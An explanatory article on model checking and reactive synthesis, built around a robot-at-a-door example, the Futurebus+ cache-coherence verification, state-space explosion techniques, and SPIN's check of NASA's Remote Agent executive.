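# Model checking and reactive synthesis: checking a policy against every course of events

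## What it means to check a policy on every path

Model checking is an automatic method for checking whether a system's behavior meets a formal requirement. The user supplies a finite model of the system, which is a graph of its possible states and the steps between them, and a specification in temporal logic, a notation for how facts change over time. A program called a model checker then searches the graph. It either confirms that the specification holds on every path or returns a counterexample, which is a path where the specification fails. Reactive synthesis starts from a specification and a model of the surroundings, and generates behavior that meets the specification. Engineers use both methods on reactive systems, which keep responding to their surroundings instead of computing one result and stopping. Examples include processors, communication protocols, lift controllers and robots.

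Such a system follows a policy, a rule that gives the action to take in each situation or after each history of observations. A policy can be a contingent plan, which branches depending on what the system observes. *Path-Tree Optimization in Discrete Partially Observable Environments using Rapidly-Exploring Belief-Space Graphs* (2022) gives a robot such a plan, a tree of paths that splits wherever the robot finds out whether a door is open.

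Contingent plans get long very quickly. If any of 10 observations can come at each of 20 steps, the plan has 10²⁰ branches, and a tester who ran a billion of them every second would need about 3,200 years to run them all. *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007) gives a general formula for the number of points that each need an action, which is (kⁿ − 1)/(k − 1) for a plan of n levels with k possible observations. That is 7 for two observations and three levels, and about 10¹⁹ for ten observations and twenty levels. Nobody can read a plan that large, and any practical set of tests covers only a tiny fraction of it.

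A model checker avoids this because many branches pass through the same states. If the policy's action depends only on the present situation, a search needs to visit each distinct state only once, however many histories lead there. This reduction depends on the policy having limited memory. *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* (2013) represents policies as graphs, with an action at each node and one arrow for each observation. A policy that acts differently after every history is an infinite tree whose branches never merge. A policy with finite memory has a finite graph, but the number of states to search can still grow exponentially with the number of components in the model, which is the method's main practical limit.

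### From proofs by hand to search

In the 1960s and 1970s, computer scientists verified programs by constructing proofs by hand. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, objected that the classical approach considered only programs with a beginning and an end, and judged them by their final result. An operating system does not normally halt, and it is correct if it responds properly to each request for as long as it runs. To express this, Pnueli borrowed two operators from the logic of tenses, F for "at some time" and G for "always". He showed that for a system with finitely many states, one can decide mechanically whether one kind of event is always followed, sooner or later, by another. The paper defined a system broadly enough to include programs that drive robots.

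In 1981 Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and independently Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France, turned the idea into a verification method. The title of Clarke and Emerson (1982), *Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic*, shows that generating behavior from a specification was a goal from the start. The reception was cool. In *Model Checking*, their lecture for the 2007 Turing Award, Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis recall that colleagues found the idea "disorienting" because logicians of programs studied whether a formula was true in any structure, while the new method checked it in one particular structure. By 1986 Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, in *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, reported checking machines of several hundred states in seconds.

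### Models, policies and paths

A model checker searches a graph called a transition system. It has a set of states, some of them initial, and a relation that contains the pair (s, s′) whenever the system can step from s to s′. Each state is labeled with the facts that are true in it. *An introduction to model checking* (Merz, 2008) requires every state to have at least one successor and adds a step that changes nothing wherever the system would otherwise stop. Every path is therefore an infinite sequence s₀, s₁, s₂, … that begins in an initial state and follows the relation.

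To check a policy, one has to build this graph from two parts, the environment model and the policy. The environment model formally describes everything outside the policy that may act on it or respond to it. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues, 2021) uses F(a, s) for the set of possible next states when action a is taken in state s. The policy π picks the action π(s). The graph then has a step from s to s′ exactly when s′ belongs to F(π(s), s). If the policy picks a single action in every state, all the remaining branching comes from the environment.

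### What the formulas mean

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single paths, and a system satisfies an LTL formula if all its paths do. Computation tree logic (CTL) describes the tree of possible futures, using A ("on all paths") or E ("on some path") in front of each temporal operator.

| Formula | Logic | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| X p | LTL | p holds at the next step |
| F p | LTL | p holds now or at some later step |
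| G p | LTL | p holds now and at every later step |
| p U q | LTL | q holds at some point, and p holds at every step before it |
| AG p | CTL | p holds in every state on every path |
| AF p | CTL | every path comes to a state where p holds: p is inevitable |
| EF p | CTL | some path comes to a state where p holds: p is possible |
| EG p | CTL | p holds all the way along some path |

X and U take the prefixes A and E in the same way. The LTL operators also nest. GF p means that p holds infinitely often, and G(request → F response) means that a response follows every request.

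The order of the symbols changes a formula's meaning. G ¬epoxy requires a robot to stay off an epoxy floor at all times, whereas ¬G epoxy requires only that it be off the floor at some moment. In the running example of *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) want the robot to avoid the epoxy floor, but they write ¬G epoxy. A checker using that formula would pass a robot that crossed the epoxy on every round.

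LTL and CTL can each express properties that the other cannot. The CTL formula AG EF start means that the system can always get back to its starting state, and Emerson and colleagues note that no LTL formula expresses this. Clarke and colleagues found that plain CTL cannot express "p eventually holds on every fair path", where a fair path is one on which certain conditions hold infinitely often. They made this expressible by restricting A and E to fair paths.

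A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined this difference formally in *Defining Liveness*. If a run violates a safety property, it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can repair the violation. Any finite run can be continued so that it satisfies a given liveness property, so no finite run is enough to establish a violation. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of paths is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. For p U q, the safety part is that p does not fail before q holds, and the liveness part is that q eventually holds.

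A counterexample to a safety property is a finite path that ends in the bad state. A counterexample to a liveness property has to be infinite, so the checker presents it as a finite path followed by a loop that the system can repeat forever.

### The robot and the door

A delivery robot must carry a parcel from a hall through a door into a room. Its policy is to go through if the door is open and wait if it is closed. Each of the six states records the robot's position (hall, doorway or room) and whether the door is open. The state with the robot in the doorway and the door closed is labelled "hit", and both states with the robot in the room are labelled "delivered". Going through takes two steps, one into the doorway and one out of it. The robot starts in the hall with the door open or closed, and after a collision it backs into the hall and starts over.

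Two environment models differ in when the door can change. In the between-turns model, it can change only when the robot has finished a turn. In the mid-move model, it can also close while the robot is in the doorway.

| State | Next states, between-turns model | Next states, mid-move model |
|---|---|---|
| hall, closed | hall closed; hall open | hall closed; hall open |
| hall, open | doorway open | doorway open |
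| doorway, open | room open; room closed | room open; room closed; doorway closed |
| doorway, closed (hit) | no path leads here | hall closed; hall open |
| room, open | room open; room closed | room open; room closed |
| room, closed | room open; room closed | room open; room closed |

"Never hit a closed door" is written G ¬hit. In the between-turns model, a search from the two starting states reaches five states, none labeled "hit", so the property holds on every path. Over 20 turns, the door can be open or closed in about a million sequences, and checking the five states covers them all. Taking turns like this is a common convention. In *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023), for instance, the agent acts and then the environment reacts, repeatedly.

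The same property fails in the mid-move model, with a two-step counterexample in which the robot sees the open door and moves into the doorway, and then the door closes on it. This problem also occurs with real robots. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) describes a robot leaving an assembly area when an obstacle that the specification had assumed to be static moves into the aisle ahead. Pnueli had earlier described the same problem in ordinary programs. One person may treat the instruction y := f(y) as a single step, while another, worried about interference, splits it into a read and a write. Only in the split version can another process change y between the two. Pnueli left the choice to whoever builds the model.

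"Eventually deliver", written F delivered, fails in both models. The counterexample is a single state with a loop, where the door is closed at every turn and the robot waits forever. However, AG EF delivered, which means that delivery always remains possible, holds in both models because some path leads into the room from every state the robot can reach.

A fairness assumption can rule out paths on which the door never opens. It is a condition on the environment that limits the check to paths on which certain things keep happening. Such assumptions are routine. Merz, for example, models a lift and checks whether it eventually serves every request, and has to switch on a fairness option in the checker so that no process stays idle forever. For the robot, the natural assumption is that the door is open at infinitely many of the robot's turns. In the between-turns model, this guarantees that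 the robot gets through, because it does so at the first such turn.

That assumption is not enough in the mid-move model, because the door may be open at every turn yet close during every move, so that the robot goes from hall to doorway to collision forever. To guarantee delivery, we must also assume that if the robot sets off infinitely often, the door stays open until the robot is through on infinitely many of those occasions. This is close to the fairness condition that Rodriguez and colleagues use, which requires a state that occurs infinitely often to be followed infinitely often by each of its possible successors. They show that a policy reaches its goal on all fair paths exactly when the goal stays reachable from every state the policy reaches. The formula AG EF delivered expresses this condition. If the door is an adversary instead, the robot's policy must succeed on every path,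 fair or not, and it fails.

*Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) requires that any assumption about the environment be one the environment can satisfy whatever the agent does. "The door is open at infinitely many turns" meets this requirement, but "the robot completes infinitely many moves" does not, because the robot might never set off. This is why the further assumption above begins with an "if".

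The robot's two-line policy was the same in all of these checks, but the verdicts changed with the environment model and the assumptions about it. In this field, "exhaustive" therefore always means exhaustive over a model. Verification is "only as good as the model of the system", according to the RWTH Aachen lecture *Quest for correctness*. Neither door model has a state in which the door is closed and the robot's sensor reports it open, so no search of either model could find an accident caused by that sensor error. A model can also produce a false alarm. If the real door has a safety catch that holds it open while anything stands in the doorway, the two-step counterexample describes a collision that cannot happen.

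How much this matters depends on the system. In the lecture with Emerson and colleagues, Sifakis observes that engineers can generate exact finite models of circuits fairly directly from the design. He suggests that this explains the method's early success with hardware. Software is harder to model this way. For robots, Tumova and colleagues state that the assumption of a perfect model of the robot and its environment does not hold in practice.

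### When the answer is a probability

A door that can close during a move may be tolerable if it does so only once in a hundred moves. Expressing this requires a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which each action leads to next states with stated probabilities. Specifications for MDPs replace CTL's "all" or "some" with a bound on a probability. For example, P≤0.02 [F hit] means that the probability of ever reaching a collision is at most 2 percent. The query P=? [ψ] leaves the bound open. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) gives its meaning as "what is the probability of ψ holding?"

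Suppose the door has a 1 percent chance of closing during any move, and some fixed chance above zero of opening whenever the robot waits. The robot then eventually sets off with probability 1. Its first move ends either in a collision or in the room, where it stays, so the probability of ever hitting the door is exactly 0.01 and the 2 percent bound holds. Across 100 separate deliveries, the chance of at least one collision is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 63 percent, so whether the policy meets the bound depends on whether the specification covers one delivery or a working week.

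"Eventually deliver" now holds with probability 1 without a fairness assumption. The path on which the door never opens is still in the model, but its probability is zero. Aminof and colleagues point out that fairness through chance and fairness as a logical condition give the same answers for goals like this one, where the agent only has to reach some state, but can give different answers for more complicated ones. The 1 percent figure is part of the model, so the bound fails if the real door closes on 3 percent of moves.

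An MDP may also leave some choices open, without assigning them probabilities, and the checker then computes the best or worst case over all the ways of making them. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes both uses. For a communication protocol, the open choice may be the order in which its processes run, and the checker computes the protocol's worst performance over all orders. For a robot, the open choice is its own action, and the checker finds a policy that achieves the best case, for example one that maximizes the probability of inspecting three sensors while avoiding some region.

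### Checking, synthesizing and enforcing

Searching for the best policy is a different task from checking a given one. Checking takes a policy as input and returns a verdict, with a counterexample if the policy fails, while synthesis produces the policy itself. *Adapting to the Behavior of Environments with Bounded Memory* (2021) contrasts synthesis with planning in a predictable world, where one execution that satisfies the specification is enough. A synthesized policy has to succeed against everything the modeled environment can do, and often no such policy exists. In that paper's example, a robot and a human share a set of lanes, and the synthesis tool reports that the specification is unrealizable because the human can always move into the robot's lane.

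The robot at the door is a smaller example. In the mid-move model, only policies that never enter the doorway guarantee "never hit a closed door". No policy in that model can also guarantee "eventually deliver", even if we assume the door is open at every turn. In the between-turns model, the original two-line policy meets both requirements if the door is open at infinitely many turns.

Enforcement happens while the system runs. A shield, for example, sits between the policy and the world and blocks or replaces actions that could lead to a violation. It can guard a policy that is too large or too opaque to check beforehand. But it can use only the run so far, and under Alpern and Schneider's definition, no finite run is enough to show that a liveness property has been violated. A component that only checks for violations could therefore never detect that the parcel will not arrive.

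Run-time protection depends on an environment model as much as the other two tasks do. A shield built from the between-turns model would let the robot go through the open door that then closes on it. One remedy is to monitor the model's assumptions as well as the robot's actions. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* presents a framework that detects when the environment violates an assumption during a task, relaxes the assumption to fit what happened, and looks for new skills that would let the robot still finish. In one case, the robot waits in the loading area until the obstacle moves away, then resumes its move.

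## The Futurebus+ cache protocol: how a model checker works and why states multiply

Futurebus+ was a design for a computer bus, the shared set of wires over which processors and memory exchange data. The IEEE, an engineering association that publishes hardware standards, proposed it in 1991. According to Poturalski (2005), in *Weryfikacja Futurebus+*, the designers wanted to write the "ultimate" bus standard, leaving their successors little to add. Each processor on such a bus keeps copies of recently used data in its cache, a small, fast memory of its own. If two caches hold the same data and one processor changes its copy, the other processor may go on computing with the old value. The standard's cache coherence protocol has to prevent this.

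Under the protocol, every cache monitors all the traffic on its bus. Caches handle memory in blocks of neighboring locations called cache lines. For each line, a cache is in one of four states: invalid (it has no copy), shared-unmodified (it has a readable copy that others may also have), exclusive-unmodified (it has the only cached copy, which matches memory), or exclusive-modified (it has the only up-to-date copy, which its processor has changed). To write to a shared line, a processor first issues an "invalidate" command, and the other caches discard their copies. Larger machines join several buses with bridges. A request that crosses a bridge takes time, so the protocol lets a module split it, which frees the bus until a separate response completes the request.

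The designers had worked on the protocol for more than four years and had checked it only informally. In 1992 a group at Carnegie Mellon University modeled it for SMV, a model checker that Kenneth McMillan had written for his doctoral thesis. They published the work as Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (1993), *Verification of the Futurebus+ Cache Coherence Protocol*. Three of them also describe it in a longer survey, Clarke, Grumberg and Long, *Verification Tools for Finite-State Concurrent Systems*, which gives the main requirements in CTL:

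| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| If one cache may write to the line, no other cache has a copy | AG (p₁.writable → ¬p₂.readable) |
| Two caches that have copies agree on the data | AG (p₁.readable ∧ p₂.readable → p₁.data = p₂.data) |
| A cache with a copy agrees with memory whenever memory is up to date | AG (p.readable ∧ ¬m.modified → p.data = m.data) |
| Every cache can always still get read access, and write access | AG EF p.readable ∧ AG EF p.writable |

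### What the model left out and what it caught

The modelers had to decide many details that the standard left open. Its English overview did not cover every scenario, its binding part was a long list of on/off flags with rules for setting and clearing them, and it did not specify how the two ends of a bridge interact. Writing the model exposed these gaps before anyone ran the checker.

The group then simplified the model. Each step is a whole transaction on one bus, so the model omits the signals that modules exchange to set up a transaction. Memory is a single one-bit cache line. The standard has two schemes for deciding which processor gets the bus next, but in the model any processor may get it. Processors issue reads and writes in any order. The model also omits parity errors and two commands for transferring data directly to and from memory. The largest configuration the group verified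 had eight processors on three buses.

These simplifications affect the results differently. Letting any processor get the bus adds behaviors, which makes the model an over-approximation in that respect, so a proof that two caches never disagree carries over to both real schemes. A proof of AG EF p.writable may not carry over, because the path to write access may depend on a turn that the real scheme never grants. Leaving out parity errors removes behaviors, so the verdict does not cover a machine in which a parity error occurs. Clarke and colleagues justify modeling a single cache line by arguing that transactions on one line cannot affect another.

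Even this reduced model contained real errors. In one, processor P1 holds an exclusive-unmodified copy of the line and P2 asks for a copy it can write to. P1 splits the request because it still has to invalidate its own copy. Meanwhile, memory supplies the line to P2, which enters the shared-unmodified state. P1 still marks its copy as exclusive, so it may write to the line without announcing it on the bus. If it does, the two caches hold different data. The fix is to make P1 switch to shared-unmodified when it splits the request, and the same change removed several related errors. Poturalski describes a similar error in which P2 asks only to read, memory splits the request, P1 writes before the request is completed, and P2 then receives an out-of-date line.

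Another error requires two buses joined by a bridge. Processors on both sides hold copies of a line, and two of them try to invalidate each other's copies at once. The standard resolves the collision by having the bridge's memory agent, the module at one end of the bridge, invalidate the copy on its own bus. The agent tries, gets a busy signal, and must wait until it detects a completed response before trying again. But the only pending response cannot complete until the agent has acted, so the system deadlocks. The fix is for the agent to stop waiting once it detects that the other processor has finished invalidating.

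Both errors depend on something happening between a request and its response, which a designer who reads the rules one at a time can easily miss. Clarke (1994), in *Automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*, wrote that these were apparently the first nontrivial errors that formal methods had found in an IEEE standard. A manufacturer can still build a faulty board from a correct standard, though. Clarke and Kurshan (1996), in *Computer-aided verification*, point to the division error in Intel's Pentium chip. By Intel's account, the designers put the division table into hardware with a script that left out a few values. The table's design was probably correct.

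### Labeling states until nothing changes

To check a CTL formula, a model checker labels each state with the subformulas that are true there, starting with the smallest and ending with the whole formula. The model of the robot at the door is small enough to check by hand. For AG ¬hit, the checker labels "doorway, closed" with hit, then labels the other five states with ¬hit, and then labels the states where AG ¬hit is true. The model satisfies the formula if every starting state gets that last label.

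The last step rests on an equation. AG ¬hit is true in a state exactly when ¬hit is true there and AG ¬hit is true in every next state. If AX Z stands for "every next state is in the set Z", then the set of states we want satisfies

Z = ¬hit ∧ AX Z.

A set that satisfies such an equation is a fixed point. The checker starts with all the states, applies the right-hand side repeatedly, and stops when a round removes no states. The result is the greatest fixed point, the largest set that satisfies the equation.

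"On all paths eventually" has a similar equation, Z = delivered ∨ AX Z. A state belongs to the set if the parcel is delivered there, or if every next state belongs to the set. This time the checker starts with the empty set and adds states until nothing changes, which gives the least fixed point. The table shows the checker computing AG ¬hit on the mid-move model, where the door can close on the robot, and AF delivered on the five reachable states of the between-turns model, where the door cannot close on the robot.

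| Round | AG ¬hit, mid-move model: states remaining | AF delivered, between-turns model: states found |
|---|---|---|
| Start | all six | none |
| 1 | all but "doorway, closed" | both room states |
| 2 | both hall states, both room states | also "doorway, open" |
| 3 | "hall, closed", both room states | also "hall, open" |
| 4 | both room states | no change |
| 5 | no change | |

In the mid-move model, only a robot already in the room is permanently safe from the door. The checker has removed both starting states, so the property fails, and the order of removal gives the counterexample. "Hall, open" was removed in round 3 because it can lead to "doorway, open", which was removed in round 2 because it can lead to "doorway, closed". In the between-turns model, delivery is inevitable once the robot sees an open door, but "hall, closed" never enters the set because it is one of its own next states.

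That self-loop is also why we start AF from the empty set. The set of all five states satisfies the equation for AF delivered too. If we assume that "hall, closed" belongs, then all its next states belong, so the equation holds even though the robot may wait forever. When we start from the empty set, we add a state only if every path from it reaches a delivery in a finite number of steps.

The checker runs the same procedure twice for a nested formula such as AG EF delivered. It first computes EF delivered, repeatedly adding any state that has at least one next state already in the set. In the mid-move model, the room states enter first, then "doorway, open", then "hall, open", then "hall, closed" and "doorway, closed" together. All six states are now labelled EF delivered, so the AG step removes none of them and the formula holds.

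Every round except the last adds or removes at least one state, so the procedure must end. The first CTL algorithm took time proportional to the length of the formula times the square of the model's size, counting both states and steps. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla reduced this to the formula's length times the model's size.

Checking time grows faster with formula length for LTL. For p U q, a checker tracks at each moment whether p holds, whether q holds, and whether p U q must still hold from the next step on. These three yes-or-no facts give 2³ = 8 combinations, which the checker combines with the states of the model. Each further temporal operator can double the number of combinations, so the time grows exponentially with the length of the formula and linearly with the size of the model. Emerson and colleagues consider this tolerable because formulas are usually short and models large.

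### Ten components, 10¹⁷ states

Checking time that is linear in the size of the model can still be very long, because the model itself can be very large. Engineers describe a large model component by component rather than state by state, and the checker has to combine the components. If each of n components has m states, the combined model may have mⁿ states. Ten components with 50 states each give 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷ joint states. A checker that visited a million of them per second would need about 3,100 years, and storing one bit for each would take 12 petabytes. An eleventh component with 50 states would multiply the number of states, the time and the memory by 50. A policy with memory is also a component, so a controller with 50 internal states can make the model 50 times larger than a model of its surroundings alone.

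This growth in the number of states is called state-space explosion, and both data and components cause it. A program that stores 250 bits has 2²⁵⁰ possible states, about 10⁷⁵. In Futurebus+, eight processors with four possible cache states each give 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations, not counting commands, pending requests, data and bridges.

No algorithm is likely to remove the problem in general. When the input is a compact description of the system's components, checking even a simple safety property is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the input. All known methods for the hardest of these problems take exponential time. LTL checking is PSPACE-complete even when the model is written out in full, because of the difficulty of handling the formula. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that work well on the systems engineers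 build, though each involves a trade-off.

### Binary decision diagrams

In 1987 McMillan, then a graduate student, realized that a checker could represent a whole set of states at once instead of storing each state separately. If states are encoded as bits, a set of states is a function of those bits that returns "true" for states in the set and "false" for all others. A binary decision diagram can store such a function compactly as a graph that tests one bit at a time, always in the same order, until it reaches "true" or "false".

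Take the function "a₁a₂ equals b₁b₂", which compares two two-bit numbers, much as the coherence requirement compares the data in two caches. A full tree of questions has 15 question nodes and 16 leaves. Merging identical parts leaves six questions and two leaves:

| Node | Bit it tests | If 0, go to | If 1, go to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₁ | node 2 | node 3 |
| 2 | b₁ | node 4 | false |
| 3 | b₁ | false | node 4 |
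| 4 | a₂ | node 5 | node 6 |
| 5 | b₂ | true | false |
| 6 | b₂ | false | true |

The remaining question is the same whether the first bits are both 0 or both 1, so both routes lead to node 4, and the diagram does not need to record which value they had.

With the bits in the order a₁, a₂, b₁, b₂, the diagram needs separate nodes for each combination of a₁ and a₂, so it grows from 8 nodes to 11. The gap widens quickly with longer numbers. For two n-bit numbers, alternating the a and b bits takes 3n + 2 nodes, while putting all the a bits first takes 3·2ⁿ − 1. At 32 bits, this is 98 nodes compared with about 13 billion.

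A model checker stores the step relation in the same way, as a function of the bits before and after the step. Each round of a fixed-point computation then becomes an operation on whole diagrams. If the order of the bits is fixed, equal sets have identical diagrams, so the checker can easily detect when a round has changed nothing. For the largest Futurebus+ configuration, Poturalski reports that SMV used about 150,000 nodes. Clarke reports that these diagrams first made it possible to check examples with 10²⁰ states, and that later refinements raised this to 10¹⁰⁰. By adding abstraction, the group verified an arithmetic unit with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ states.

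The drawback of these diagrams is that their size is hard to predict. Finding the best variable order is intractable in general, and for some functions no order helps. The standard example is the middle bit of the product of two n-bit numbers, whose diagram grows exponentially with n whatever the order. A huge state count is therefore a poor guide to how hard a system is to check. In the Futurebus+ model, the diagrams grew exponentially with the number of cache lines, which is one reason the group modeled only one line.

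### Leaving out orders, long runs and detail

Partial-order reduction saves work when components act independently. If ten processes each take one step and no step affects another, they can do so in 3,628,800 orders, which together pass through 1,024 joint states. All the orders end in the same state, so the checker can follow just one of them, through 11 states. This suits software, where processes run at their own pace. The specification must not depend on the order of these steps, so it generally can't use the operator X, "at the next step". The reduction saves little when every step affects the others.

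Bounded model checking gives up on seeing every run to the end. The checker picks a number k and writes a logical formula that is true exactly when a counterexample of length k exists. It then passes the formula to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. For the robot in the mid-move model, the formula for k = 2 is

start(s₀) ∧ step(s₀, s₁) ∧ step(s₁, s₂) ∧ hit(s₂),

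and the solver finds "hall, open", "doorway, open", "doorway, closed". For k = 1 there is no solution. Emerson and colleagues give an industrial example, a circuit with 9,510 one-bit memory elements and 9,499 inputs. The formula had four million variables, and the solver found the shortest error, 37 steps long, in 69 seconds.

If the solver finds nothing, there may still be an error that takes more than k steps to reach. In the between-turns model, the robot can reach every reachable state within three steps, so a search to depth three is conclusive. For a real circuit, a sufficient depth is usually very hard to work out. Bounded checking is therefore mainly a way to find errors, though engineers can combine it with other techniques, such as induction, to prove that there are none.

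Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement merges states. Suppose the robot in the between-turns model starts in front of an open door, and we want to show that it eventually delivers. An abstraction that leaves out the door has three states: hall, doorway and room. Some original hall state can lead to a hall state, so the merged hall state has a loop, and the checker reports a counterexample in which the robot stays there forever. The counterexample is spurious because it fails at the first step in the original model, where a robot facing an open door always sets off. This failure shows that the abstraction is missing the state of the door. Once the hall state is split into one with the door open and one with it closed, the property holds.

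If the property had held on the first attempt, it would also have held for the original model, because merging states only adds paths. This reasoning applies to properties that must hold on all paths, but not to AG EF delivered, which requires a path to delivery from every reachable state, because merging may have created that path.

Clarke and Kurshan describe a video decoder chip that was checked with an earlier version of this idea. An engineer at Bell Labs named the parts of a controller that probably mattered, and the tool adjusted the reduced model from there. It found a buffer overflow in about 90 seconds. After the repair, it proved that the buffer could no longer overflow by searching 2.5 million states, compared with an estimated 10³⁰ in the full model. On other designs, the loop can keep adding detail until the reduced model is as large as the original.

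### From eight processors to any number

A bus standard has to work for however many processors a manufacturer attaches, but the group checked at most eight. Errors in larger systems often show up with eight processors too, but this isn't guaranteed. In a cache protocol for a research machine at Sun, verifiers found an error that appears only in models with more than three nodes, and another protocol could have an error that appears only with nine or more.

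Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that no algorithm can decide, for every family of finite-state systems, whether a property holds at all sizes. In their proof, each process stores one cell of a computer's memory tape, so n processes can imitate any program that uses at most n cells. They stop if it needs more. The property "the imitated program never halts" is easy to check for any particular n. It holds for all n exactly when the program never halts, and Turing showed that no algorithm can decide that for every program. A check with eight processes shows only that the program does not halt within eight cells.

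The theorem rules out a method that works for every family, but people can still settle particular families. One way is to find a process I that can imitate one processor and can also imitate itself running alongside one more processor. By induction, process I can then imitate any number of processors, so any property that holds on all paths of I holds for every size.

Poturalski works through this for Futurebus+. The processor model cannot serve as I, because one of two processors may hold a modified copy while the other has none, and together they can issue commands that no single processor can issue in any one state. If the model is allowed to issue these extra commands, the enlarged process stands for any number of processors. However, a person had to find this enlarged process, and the proof covers only one bus. McMillan later verified the protocol of a Stanford multiprocessor for N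 processors, using SMV as a proof assistant, in *Parameterized Verification of the FLASH Cache Coherence Protocol by Compositional Model Checking*.

### Certificates and neural networks

A model checker is a complicated program that may contain errors, so checkers increasingly support a positive answer with a certificate that a simpler program can verify. For a safety property, the certificate is an inductive invariant: a set of states that includes every starting state and no bad state, and that no step leads out of. In the between-turns model, the five reachable states form such a set. Since 2024, the Hardware Model Checking Competition, which runs rival checkers on a shared collection of circuits, has required certificates. In *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition*, Froleyks, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that the certificates were compact and added little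 to the running time. The winning checker also outperformed the best earlier one, which had produced no certificates.

The certificate for liveness is different. It is a ranking function, which assigns each state a number that must fall as the system makes progress. If the robot starts at an open door in the between-turns model, we can assign 2 to "hall, open", 1 to "doorway, open" and 0 to the room. Every step before delivery lowers the number, and the number cannot fall below zero, so the robot must eventually deliver. No number works for "hall, closed", because the robot may stay there and the number would have to be lower than itself.

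Finding a ranking function for a real circuit is difficult, and much harder than checking one. Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Model Checking*, therefore trained a neural network on randomly generated runs of a circuit until its output behaved like a ranking function for an LTL specification. A solver then checked the network against all possible steps of the circuit, including those absent from the training runs. On a set of standard hardware designs, the method outperformed leading academic and commercial model checkers. The solver has to analyze the network as well as the circuit, which favors small networks. If training produces a network that isn't a valid ranking function, the solver rejects it, so the engineer loses some time but doesn't accept a false proof.

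## NASA's Remote Agent: model checking a program that carries out plans

Remote Agent was an AI system that NASA built to run a spacecraft without step-by-step instructions from the ground. On 17 May 1999 it took control of Deep Space 1, a probe launched the previous October to test new technology. Two years earlier, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center had model checked part of Remote Agent's code and found five errors. The program deadlocked within a day of taking control because of an error of the same form as one of those five, in code that the group had not checked.

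Mission controllers normally send a spacecraft long sequences of timed commands, but Remote Agent accepted goals instead. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) lists the two goals Remote Agent had on Deep Space 1, which were to spend an hour a day working out the spacecraft's orbit and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. Three components turned these goals into commands.

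The planner searched for a schedule of tasks that would achieve the goals without breaking any rule in its model of the spacecraft. For example, it had to schedule photographs of asteroids to work out the orbit, and the turns that pointed the camera at them. The search took 50 to 90 minutes on the onboard computer. The executive then carried out the plan. It broke each task into commands, ran several tasks at once, and monitored the conditions they needed, such as the camera being on. The third component, Livingstone, diagnosed faults by comparing sensor readings with those its model predicted. If the camera did not respond, Livingstone could suggest resetting it. If no repair worked, the executive dropped the plan, put the spacecraft on standby and requested a new plan.

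Together the three components amounted to a policy, but nobody could write it out in advance because the planner produced a new piece of it each time it ran. The Ames group checked part of the executive, which stayed the same whatever plan it received. Bernard and colleagues point out that such code also stays the same between missions, so several missions can share the work of verifying it. However, a correct executive can still carry out a bad plan.

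### Locks and a daemon

In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe the executive as three layers. The bottom layer provides core services for running tasks concurrently. The middle layer contains modules such as the one that runs plans, and the top layer contains the tasks specific to the mission. The 1997 check covered a subset of the core services, mainly the operations on a lock table.

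The lock table exists because tasks can conflict. One task may need the camera on while another needs it off, so a task has to lock a property such as "camera on" before making it true. A separate database records which properties currently hold on the spacecraft. If the camera switches off while a task has "camera on" locked, the table no longer matches the database, and every task that relies on the camera has to stop. A background process called the daemon sleeps until the table or the database changes, then checks for such mismatches.

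The group checked two requirements. The release property says that a task releases all its locks before it terminates. The abort property says that if a locked property breaks, all the tasks that rely on it terminate, either by themselves or because the daemon aborts them. The first is a safety property, and the group wrote it as a test at the end of each task. The second is a liveness property, which they wrote in LTL as

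G (broken → F informed).

It has the same form as "a response follows every request".

### How SPIN checks an LTL formula

The group used SPIN, a model checker for concurrent software that Gerard Holzmann developed at Bell Labs. The user describes each process in a language called PROMELA. SPIN then combines the processes into one transition system, in which one process moves at a time, in any order. *The Model Checker SPIN* (Holzmann, 1997) explains that the program checks a formula by searching for a single path that violates it, whereas a CTL checker labels states with subformulas.

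The first step is to negate the formula. The negation of the abort property is

F (broken ∧ G ¬informed),

which means that at some point a property is broken and from then on the tasks are never informed. SPIN translates this into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads an infinite path one state at a time. The automaton accepts the path if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often. Two states are enough here:

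| Automaton state | Facts in the system's current state | Next automaton state |
|---|---|---|
| watching | anything | watching |
| watching | broken, not informed | alarm (accepting) |
| alarm | not informed | alarm |
| alarm | informed | none: this run ends |

When a property breaks, the automaton may either keep monitoring or move to "alarm", which amounts to guessing that the tasks will never be informed of this break. If the tasks are later informed, that run ends. The automaton accepts the path if at least one run stays in "alarm" forever.

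SPIN next runs the system and the automaton in lockstep. Each state of the combined graph pairs a system state with an automaton state, so this automaton can at most double the number of states. An accepted run is an infinite path through the combined graph that keeps returning to "alarm". Because the graph is finite, such a path exists exactly when the search can reach some pair containing "alarm" from the start and then get back to that same pair.

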